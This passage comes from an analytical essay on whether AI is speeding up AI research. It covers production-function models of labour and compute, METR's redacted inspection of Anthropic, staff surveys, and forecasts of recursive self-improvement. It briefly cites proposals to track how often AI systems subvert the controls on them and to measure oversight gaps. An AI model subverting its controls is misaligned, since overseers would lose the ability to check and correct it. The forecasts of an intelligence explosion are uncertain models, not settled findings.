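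The eightfold figure covers everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so part of the rise may have come from product work that doesn't improve models, which would make the estimate too high. But AI surely helps with some work besides coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's overall guess is about 2.5. An uplift of 1.6 to 2.8 seems a fairer summary of the evidence from code alone, and even that range depends on the assumed 50% share.

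### From faster researchers to faster research

Researchers who work 2.83 times as fast won't make progress 2.83 times as fast if their experiments still have to share the same chips. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt suggests a Cobb-Douglas function for the whole laboratory:

speed of AI R&D = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

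Labour here means how fast the staff effectively work, which is the same as Kwa's uplift. Greenblatt stresses that making everyone twice as fast is worth much more than hiring twice as many people. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 makes AI R&D 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa thinks this may explain why Anthropic said in April that AI was well short of doubling its overall pace of progress.

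Greenblatt chose the weights by judgement and considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible too. The table applies all three labour weights to estimates from Kwa's argument.

| Researcher uplift | Labour weight 0.3 | Labour weight 0.55 | Labour weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.84 (mixed, wordy code; low end) | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.53 |
| 2.08 (mixed, wordy code; high end) | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
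| 2.83 (all code alike) | 1.37 | 1.77 | 2.07 |

AI models also improve because companies use more compute to train them. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, by a factor of 1.77, overall progress is about 1.5 times as fast.

The exponents in this function determine the result of the marginal test, so choosing them means assuming which input is the bottleneck. With Greenblatt's main values, 10% more effective labour makes research 5.4% faster and 10% more compute makes it 4.4% faster, so labour is narrowly the bottleneck. With exponents of 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute, compute is the bottleneck by a wide margin.

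Changes in total output don't show what the weights are either, because compute has been growing too. Kwa puts the growth at about threefold a year, which would make research 1.64 times as fast under the main weights, nearly as much as an uplift of 2.83 would. A speed-up in research therefore doesn't by itself show which input caused it. However, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's recent acceleration.

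The weights can in principle be estimated from spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company does its research as cheaply as possible, each input's weight equals its share of the budget. A company that spends $2 billion on researchers and $3 billion on compute would pay $20 million for 1% more labour and $30 million for 1% more compute. If the last dollar spent on each input brings the same progress, the extra compute must bring 1.5 times as much progress as the extra labour, which gives weights of 0.4 for labour and 0.6 for compute.

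This works only if the company already divides its money correctly. Cunningham and colleagues accept that when a company doesn't minimise its costs, its spending shows only what it believes about its inputs. They also found no data on how much AI companies spend on running their own research agents. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. That compute does the work of labour, so labour and compute are becoming harder to separate.

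Cobb-Douglas also keeps the weights constant however fast the researchers become. If labour and compute were instead complements, with an elasticity of 0.5 and starting weights of 0.55 and 0.45, an uplift of 2.83 with the same number of chips would make research 1.55 times as fast, rather than 1.77 times as under Cobb-Douglas. The value of extra labour on the marginal test would fall from 0.55 to 0.30 and that of compute would rise from 0.45 to 0.70, so the bottleneck would have moved from people to chips. If compute were a strict bottleneck, faster researchers would not speed up research.

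### Whether labour can replace compute

The elasticity between labour and compute is separate from Kwa's, which is between coding and other work. Good researchers can sometimes save compute by designing a cleverer experiment or dropping a bad idea before testing it, but many ideas still need a large and expensive test. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024.

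The idea is that companies buy more of an input when it gets cheaper, and that they do so to a greater extent if it is a good replacement for the others. If *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the average wage and *r* is the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will choose

ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* × ln(*w*/*r*) + a constant

If wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per person should rise by a factor of 2^*σ*. Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to 27 yearly observations, with a separate constant for each company, and estimated *σ* at 2.58. On this estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes.

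They then tried a second version, because a researcher who works on a large model may need larger experiments. This version replaces total research compute with the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models that the compute could run. The estimate of *σ* fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace these experiments at all.

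An imaginary company shows how the same history can support both answers. Over ten years, its wages double, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and its research compute and the size of its largest training run both grow a thousandfold. The number of staff stays the same. Wages have risen 20-fold relative to the price of compute, and compute per person has risen 1,000-fold, so *σ* is ln 1,000 ÷ ln 20, or 2.3. However, a near-frontier experiment now uses 1,000 times as much compute and costs 100 times as much, or 50 times as much relative to a salary. The company still runs the same number of these experiments per person, so it hasn't replaced any of them with labour despite the higher cost, and *σ* is 0.

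Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods.

| Data | *σ* with total research compute | *σ* with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They consider the results similar in every case, but pricing chips differently lowers the estimate from 2.58, which implies substitutes, to 0.89, which implies complements. The 0.89 is too uncertain to distinguish from 1, the dividing line between the two, but an estimate that changes this much with the pricing method isn't very reliable.

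The second column looks more stable because of a poorly supported assumption about research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on it, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In their data, the number of near-frontier experiments a company has the compute to run therefore never changes, whatever the price, which makes an elasticity near zero hard to avoid. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed a lot over time.

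The ratio is in doubt, since the figures Denain and Wu use for OpenAI in 2024 imply about nine to one, not one to three, though the two sources may define training differently. A wrong ratio would not affect the estimate of *σ* if it was constant, because the equation's constant would absorb the error, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was. If the imaginary company had cut its near-frontier experiments per person to a fifth as they became 50 times as expensive, *σ* would be 0.41 instead of 0.

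The rest of the data is also rough. The staff numbers include people in operations and product teams, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. All of it predates capable research agents, which may not replace compute the same way people do.

It is unclear which version is closer to the truth. The first has better data. But if total compute were the right measure, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, and doing so changed it completely. The answer depends largely on how well small experiments predict results in large models. If tests at a thousandth of full size were always reliable, near-frontier experiments would hardly matter, and agents that got better at predicting large-scale results from small tests could ease a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham and colleagues on a paper that describes the 2025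 findings as inconclusive.

### What the totals can't separate

Even a perfect estimate of these elasticities wouldn't show which stage to expand. Suppose coding used to take half the time at two laboratories, and merged code has risen eightfold at both. In the first, finished experiments wait a month for a reviewer. In the second, reviewers have time to spare, but experiments wait for one of the few people who can decide what to try next. More reviewers would help only the first, but Kwa's model gives both laboratories an uplift of 2.83 because it combines reviewing, interpreting and planning in the single quantity *o*. Splitting *o* into separate stages would require records of the time and work at each one, and anyone with those records could look for the queue directly.

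Totals can also make strict bottlenecks look like flexible ones. Suppose half of a company's improvements come from projects that only more chips would speed up, and the other half from projects that only more researchers would speed up. Either 10% more compute or 10% more labour would then give the company 5% more improvements. Someone who saw only the totals would infer a Cobb-Douglas production function with equal weights. Yet no project can replace either input with the other, and the company could get more improvements without adding chips or researchers by moving spare chips from the second group to the first.

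Cunningham and colleagues suggest three ways for companies to get better evidence on labour and compute. The best would be to give teams random amounts of both, but this is expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

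The three answers would show roughly how well one input can replace the other. Under Cobb-Douglas, the product of the first two gains equals the third. If a manager expects 1.3 times the progress from twice the researchers, 1.3 times from twice the compute and 2 times from both, the inputs are complements, because 1.3 × 1.3 is only 1.69. Managers may guess badly, but asking individual teams could reveal differences that don't appear in a company-wide total.

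## Staff reports and outside inspection of AI companies

People who work in AI companies can say a lot about what slows them down, but surveys have usually covered how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic's staff have given higher estimates over time. Among heavy users in a survey from late 2025, the median estimate was a factor of 2 and the mean was above 3, according to wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong. Some very large estimates raised the mean. In March 2026, 130 staff answered a Slack poll, and the median estimate was about four times the output. By October, staff were saying that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that people voted in those later polls with emoji reactions.

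The three figures don't form a reliable trend, because the people, the models and the method changed each time. With a labour weight of 0.55, even a fourfold researcher uplift would make AI R&D 2.1 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was well short of doubling its pace of progress. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey was little use for judging the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

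### Why people overestimate the gain

METR ran a larger survey between February and April 2026, with 349 technical workers from many organisations. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked in three ways how much more *valuable* their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

The reported speed-up can differ from the rise in the value of the work because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher used to spend the whole 40-hour week preparing and analysing experiments, and the cluster has no room for more experiments. AI cuts this work to 20 hours. The researcher spends the other 20 hours on dashboards that would have taken 200 hours by hand, but are worth only as much as 10 hours of the old work on experiments. Without AI, the week's tasks would have taken 240 hours, so the researcher can truthfully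 report a sixfold speed-up. But the value of the week's work has risen by a quarter, from the equivalent of 40 hours of the old work to 50. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff may have answered its surveys in this way.

People also misjudge their own speed. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial were wrong about AI's effect on theirs by about 40 percentage points. METR's employees, who presumably know that result well, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the 2026 survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and respondents who used AI more reported larger gains, so enthusiasts may have raised the average.

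METR examined seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. Another seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was in quantity rather than value. The last two gave too little detail to judge.

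### Whether staff can name the bottleneck

Exaggeration by staff matters less for finding the bottleneck than for measuring the total gain. Suppose staff say that AI has made coding 10 times as fast, analysis 4 times as fast and review 2 times as fast. If every figure is double the truth, coding is really 5 times as fast, analysis is 2 times as fast and review is no faster. The staff are wrong about the size of the gain but right that coding has sped up most and review least.

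Some of the most useful evidence of this kind comes from interviews that METR held at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to Brinsa, one researcher recalled that some experiments never happened because coding a single idea took a day or two, whereas with AI people tested many more of their ideas. Another described researchers as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", as quoted in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model. This remark is more useful for locating the limit than the twelvefold figure, because the researcher names two stages that still hold up work and one that no longer does.

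However, people notice the delays in their own work and may know little about the rest of the loop. A researcher who waits two days for chips will complain about chips, even if the finished result then waits a month to be built into the main model. Frequent small delays are also more memorable than rare long ones. Staff can also disagree about the bottleneck. A third interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for Anthropic's speed-up, which suggests that people were in short supply as well.

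A survey could reduce these problems by asking about particular pieces of work. Each researcher might list the last five candidates they worked on, where each one waited longest, and what they did in the meantime. The company could check the answers against its logs and count a wait as a smaller loss if the researcher did equally valuable work during it. METR recommends asking managers and staff who study productivity about value, since they may give less biased answers than the people doing the work. It also asked its 349 respondents how they divide their time and how much they use AI for each activity, but has not yet had the capacity to analyse all of these answers.

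### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An outside inspector can compare staff reports with company data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the most detailed inspection of this kind so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

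*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic showed it. Anthropic shared measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used for each, and benchmark scores for internal models. It also shared its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up research and its forecasts for a future model. METR examined records and people's accounts but did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, though it gave more access than METR had expected.

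Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
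| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty varies give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or to its models being less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A slow period before late 2025 could also make the later pace look more impressive.

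The unreleased models' scores strengthen the case for a lasting change in the pace of progress, because they make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. As Mowshowitz points out, someone could still argue this from the public models alone.

AECI is a better measure of what the research loop achieves than merged code or completed experiments, since extra code that improves nothing won't raise it. But it combines the effects of every stage. Larger training runs also raise it, although METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% figure is subjective and very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had reached no consensus on it. METR also found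 that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers had seen early signs that this might change.

### What METR found about bottlenecks

According to Lorica, METR saw no clear obstacle that would stop research from speeding up further in the coming year. Anthropic can therefore probably keep relieving its limits for that long, but the finding doesn't show which limit matters most. On the marginal test, some stage is always the bottleneck. If review limited a laboratory's output all year, but the laboratory hired enough reviewers every month to keep output growing, an inspector could correctly report that nothing would prevent faster progress. Adding reviewers would still bring more improvements than adding anything else.

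METR may know more about where the limit was than it could publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to say where a redaction mattered, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Even with the full data, an outsider might therefore not be sure where the limit was.

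Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, defended the redactions on the same grounds in a post that the Associated Press reported. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but conceded the redactions made those conclusions harder to check. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

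There are other reasons for caution. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety research and capabilities work.

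The inspection revealed a gap between what Anthropic had told the public and what it believed. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But in the private version Anthropic also said the true factor could plausibly be above 2, and METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

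The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold at AI-driven progress twice as fast as before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### Tadepalli's objection

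Following METR's 80% figure, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to work out how fast researchers must have become for AI to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the hidden evidence.

Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling the overall pace of progress requires them to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, researcher uplift must be the square of that, or about 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10. Cotra notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff reported.

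That agreement depends on the assumption that compute for experiments has grown no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that it has probably grown faster. Faster researchers have more ideas worth testing, which makes each additional chip more valuable, so a sensible company will put more chips into research.

Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, which make the value of one more chip proportional to (labour ÷ compute)^0.55. If AI makes researchers twice as fast, the next chip becomes 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as valuable. A company that can get chips at a constant price will keep adding them until the value of one more falls back to that price, which happens when R&D compute has also doubled. Research is then 1.46 × 1.37 = 2 times as fast, where 1.46 comes from the faster researchers and 1.37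 from the extra chips.

Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms give each one's share, 55% for AI labour and 45% for compute. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to the two together, so AI labour accounts for 44% of the acceleration and R&D compute for 36%. METR attributed the remaining 20% to other causes.

The weakest assumption is that the price of chips stays constant. A company may have to pay more for each additional chip, or take it from customers who would have paid well to use it. If every doubling of R&D compute multiplies the cost of the next chip by 2^*e*, AI labour's share of the joint effect is (0.55 + *e*) ÷ (1 + *e*). The table shows what this implies if researchers become twice as fast.

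| Cost of the next chip after R&D compute doubles | Growth in R&D compute | AI labour's share of the joint effect | AI labour's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.00 times | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5 times as high | 1.40 times | 72% | 57% |
| 2.5 times as high | 1.23 times | 81% | 64% |
| No more chips at any price | none | 100% | 80% |

AI labour's share of the joint effect therefore stays below half only if chips are fairly easy to get. According to Barlark, Tadepalli accepts that a constant chip price is unlikely, but calculates that the share would reach 80% only if the cost of the next chip rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Barlark reports that the share could also reach 80% if Anthropic was slow to move its chips, but only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli doubts it was that slow, because AI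 companies pay such close attention to how they divide their compute.

This argument is about what Anthropic had reason to do. It includes no data on what Anthropic did, and the public figures on the company's compute are too broad to test it. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of serving customers. Even if R&D compute had grown at the same rate, fourfold growth every year would help sustain the old pace of progress. R&D compute could explain an acceleration only if its growth had sped up. Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out faster growth only in *training* compute, not in compute for experiments.

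The disagreement may be partly about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic moved more chips into research only because AI had made them more useful, it is fair to credit AI with both the faster work and the extra chips, since neither would have been there without it. METR may have counted this way. If the question is how much AI would have achieved if R&D compute had followed its earlier trend, Tadepalli's lower share is the better answer.

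Cotra's estimate also depends heavily on the compute assumption. Suppose algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast, and labour and compute have equal weights. If R&D compute stayed on its old path, researcher uplift would have to be 2.5², or 6.25. If R&D compute grew in step with uplift, an uplift of 2.5 would be enough, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That lower figure equals Kwa's overall guess from Anthropic's code output and is far below 12. The apparent match between Cotra's calculation and the staff polls therefore only weakly supports either.

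Greenblatt's weights determine the bottleneck in advance, so neither side's argument identifies it. A limit on R&D compute would slow progress in either case, but it would undo more of the recent acceleration if Tadepalli is right.

### What the companies measure and publish

Regular measurements from inside companies would settle some of this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen kinds of measurement, including tests of AI's research skills and counts of researchers. Several could help locate a bottleneck, although most were designed to show how far automation has gone and whether people can still oversee it.

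- Researchers' time allocation could show that people have moved from writing code to checking it. If checking grew from 5 hours a week to 20, review would be a likelier bottleneck than before.
- The distribution of compute could show whether experiments are getting more chips, which is the evidence missing from the argument over METR's 80%.
- The capital share, meaning the part of R&D spending that goes on compute rather than staff, could show which of the two a company is buying more of.
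- Retrospectives on oversight would look back at AI-written work to find the errors that reviewers missed. They would show whether review had become faster only because it had become worse.

Chan and colleagues also suggest recording where companies use AI for high-stakes decisions, what agents have permission to do, and how often AI systems subvert the controls on them. They define an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a research process needs and the oversight it gets. Agents can widen the gap by producing more work that needs checking, but it can also grow because a company chooses not to use reviewers who have time to spare. A wide gap is a warning about safety, but it doesn't prove that review is slowing progress.

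Anthropic and OpenAI now publish more about how much work AI does than about where that work is delayed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations continuing access to its systems and data. OpenAI has published agent workdays, experiments per active experimenter, and some changes in how it allocates chips.

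*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) makes a more demanding proposal for compute. Each company would log every workload with its chip-hours, its owner, when it ran and, for research jobs, any agent that started it. The company would then publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. The breakdown would include idle compute, such as spare machines and new racks not yet in use. But the log is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, and it doesn't record when jobs were submitted. An auditor could therefore see that the chips were fully used but not whether other jobs were waiting. Adding the submission time would fix this with little extra work.

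The next table compares what these measures provide with the records that would help to find a bottleneck.

| Signal | Closest measure that companies publish or researchers propose | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Backlogs | Experiments per active experimenter | Number of candidates waiting at each stage, and for how long |
| Compute use | Allocation of compute; idle share | Waiting jobs, reasons for the wait, and the value of the next run |
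| Review latency | Measures of oversight; staff time | Full range of waiting times for each kind of review, with reading time kept separate |
| Rejected and untried candidates | None | Number tried, reasons for rejection, and results of retesting a sample |

Rejected candidates are the largest omission and the hardest for a company to disclose. A complete log would save a competitor from repeating thousands of failed experiments and might point it to good ideas that the company had wrongly dropped. Concern about helping competitors is a strong reason to keep such a log private, but a weaker reason to withhold waiting times, which reveal no techniques, though a competitor might still learn something from them about where to invest.

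Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect sensitive measures confidentially and publish them as industry-wide totals. Such totals could hide individual companies' bottlenecks by combining data from companies short of chips with data from companies short of reviewers.

An inspector with METR's level of access could instead publish a few ratios for each company. By Little's law, a stage that completes 100 candidates a week and has 300 in progress or waiting takes an average of three weeks per candidate. The inspector could publish only the three-week average, since the 100 and the 300 might reveal how much research the company does. The inspector could also report the share of retested rejected candidates that proved to be real improvements, without naming the ideas.

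## How the location of the limit changes forecasts of AI progress

Even a few published waiting times would help forecasters, because the same productivity data can support very different forecasts. Suppose AI makes a laboratory's researchers four times as effective, and its research compute triples. With Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, research becomes 4^0.55 × 3^0.45 = 3.5 times as fast. If compute stays flat, research becomes 2.1 times as fast. If people have to review every improvement and can handle only 1.5 times as many, the laboratory can adopt improvements only 1.5 times as fast.

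| Case | Pace relative to today | Time to make six years' progress at today's pace | Pace if researcher uplift then doubles to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute triples | 3.5 | 1.7 years | 5.1 |
| Compute stays flat | 2.1 | 2.8 years | 3.1 |
| Human review caps adoption | 1.5 | 4 years | 1.5 |

A perfectly accurate survey of researchers would find the same fourfold uplift in all three cases. The forecasts diverge more as AI improves, because the third laboratory gains nothing from better agents. Cotra notes that if the recent acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That would require the company to keep easing each new limit almost as soon as it appears.

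### Whether progress would keep accelerating

The table treats uplift as given, but better AI also helps researchers to build the next AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning one that needs no growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. In their basic model, the condition is

*e*₁ + (*e*₂ × *e*₃) > 1

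Here *e*₁ is the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when algorithms become 1% more efficient, leaving aside any extra help from AI. It is below 1 if ideas get harder to find. A 1% gain in efficiency also makes AI models *e*₂% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability raises the rate of new improvements by *e*₃%.

Suppose the three values are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8. The total is 1.1, so progress accelerates. If a shortage of chips for experiments halves *e*₃ to 0.4, the total is 0.9 and the acceleration eventually stops. A bottleneck can therefore reverse the long-term forecast even if AI keeps getting better at research.

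Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate where the industry stands using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that each extra point would have to raise AI R&D productivity by at least 15%, and estimate from engineers' reported uplift that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would rise 4-fold at 15% and 2.4-fold at 9%. The 9% may be too high if much of the engineers' extra work ends up waiting in a queue, but Cunningham and colleagues also see ample evidence that the gain per point has been increasing.

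In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham list shortages that could end an acceleration, including data, experiments, and compute for training or inference. AI might also get better at improving algorithms without getting better at the rest of R&D. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Review and testing have a more explicit place in a similar model by Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if

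*R* = *χ* × *a* ÷ *h* > 1

where *a* is how strongly better AI could raise research productivity, *χ* is the share of that gain that survives the development process, and *h* is how quickly further progress gets harder. If *a* is twice *h*, gains grow only when more than half of them survive. At 40%, *R* is 0.8, and at 60% it is 1.2. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold by improving its reviews and tests, without a better model. In the basic version, hiring more staff or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing *R*, so fast progress alone doesn't show that the threshold has passed.

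### A million researchers and one next step

Automating research would also let a company run a huge number of AI researchers at once, but they might not all have useful work to do. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, while two research teams doing identical work discover hardly anything more than one team would.

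In Trammell's model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide and coordinate the work and combine the results. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents is one example of this technology. If it improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual forecasts still hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion happens more gradually. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

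Copies of one AI model are easy to coordinate because they can share code and logs without any training. But they also tend to have the same blind spots. Zhou and colleagues' four agents, for example, all settled on the same main source of training data within an hour. Trammell thinks that a shortage of research inputs has usually mattered more in the past, and that hardly anyone has studied how far AI research can run in parallel. Researchers could test this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the NanoGPT problem for a fixed period and finding the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

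Each AI researcher could also get better at choosing what to try. This skill is called "research taste" in the AI Futures Model, a forecast of when AI will automate its own development. Compute limits how many experiments a company can run, but better taste lets it learn more from each one. If a company runs 1,000 experiments a month and better taste raises the share that yield an improvement from 1% to 2%, it gains ten more improvements a month without adding chips. Kwa based a simpler model, with eight parameters, on the AI Futures Model. According to METR's *Notes*, the simpler model's February 2026 forecast was that AI would automate 99% of AI R&D in about 2032. Progress after that date could still be fast or slow, depending on the limits that remain.

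### Davidson's case that compute limits come late

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that compute probably wouldn't stop such an explosion until a late stage. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

Sceptics reply that AI researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and that once those experiments are as efficient as possible, researchers can run more only by getting more chips. Progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find. Epoch AI supported this objection with an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7.

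If labour and compute start with equal weights in a CES function and compute stays fixed, the maximum speed of progress is 2^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)) times today's, where *σ* is the elasticity. The table shows this maximum and the speeds the same function gives for smaller increases in labour.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
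| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no maximum |

Estimates of the elasticity from the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the maximum speed somewhere between 2 and 100 times today's. Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research.

Economic estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital are messy, and they often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold. An intelligence explosion could change it many thousandfold. Most estimates also cover short periods. Over longer periods, firms find new ways to use plentiful workers, and the elasticity seems to approach 1. This takes people years or decades, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

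The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. That is a small sample of guesses, but smarter researchers can surely get more out of the same cluster than a larger number of ordinary ones.

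Davidson also argues against treating compute as the fixed input, because research needs chips only to run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A company could therefore increase both its labour and its number of experiments without new hardware.

The low maximum speeds seem implausible to Davidson. Trillions of superintelligent researchers could run smaller tests, stop bad ones early, and optimise every part of the software. Davidson finds it hard to believe that this would speed up progress by a factor of less than 10, and somewhat hard to believe that the factor would be less than 30. This is the main reason for putting the elasticity between 0.83 and 1. Compute would also have to block all of several possible routes to better AI, such as cleverer experiments, better tools around existing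 models, and models that produce their own training data.

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%. The term means that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Effective training compute counts gains from better algorithms as extra compute.

The table only partly supports the idea that compute limits arrive late. With ten times the labour, an elasticity of 0.83 gives nearly the same speed as an elasticity of 1. But with 1,000 times the labour, which Davidson counts as an early stage, it gives only a third of the speed. Much of the argument also rests on intuitions about the maximum, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could believe the maximum is low.

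### Near-frontier experiments and other replies

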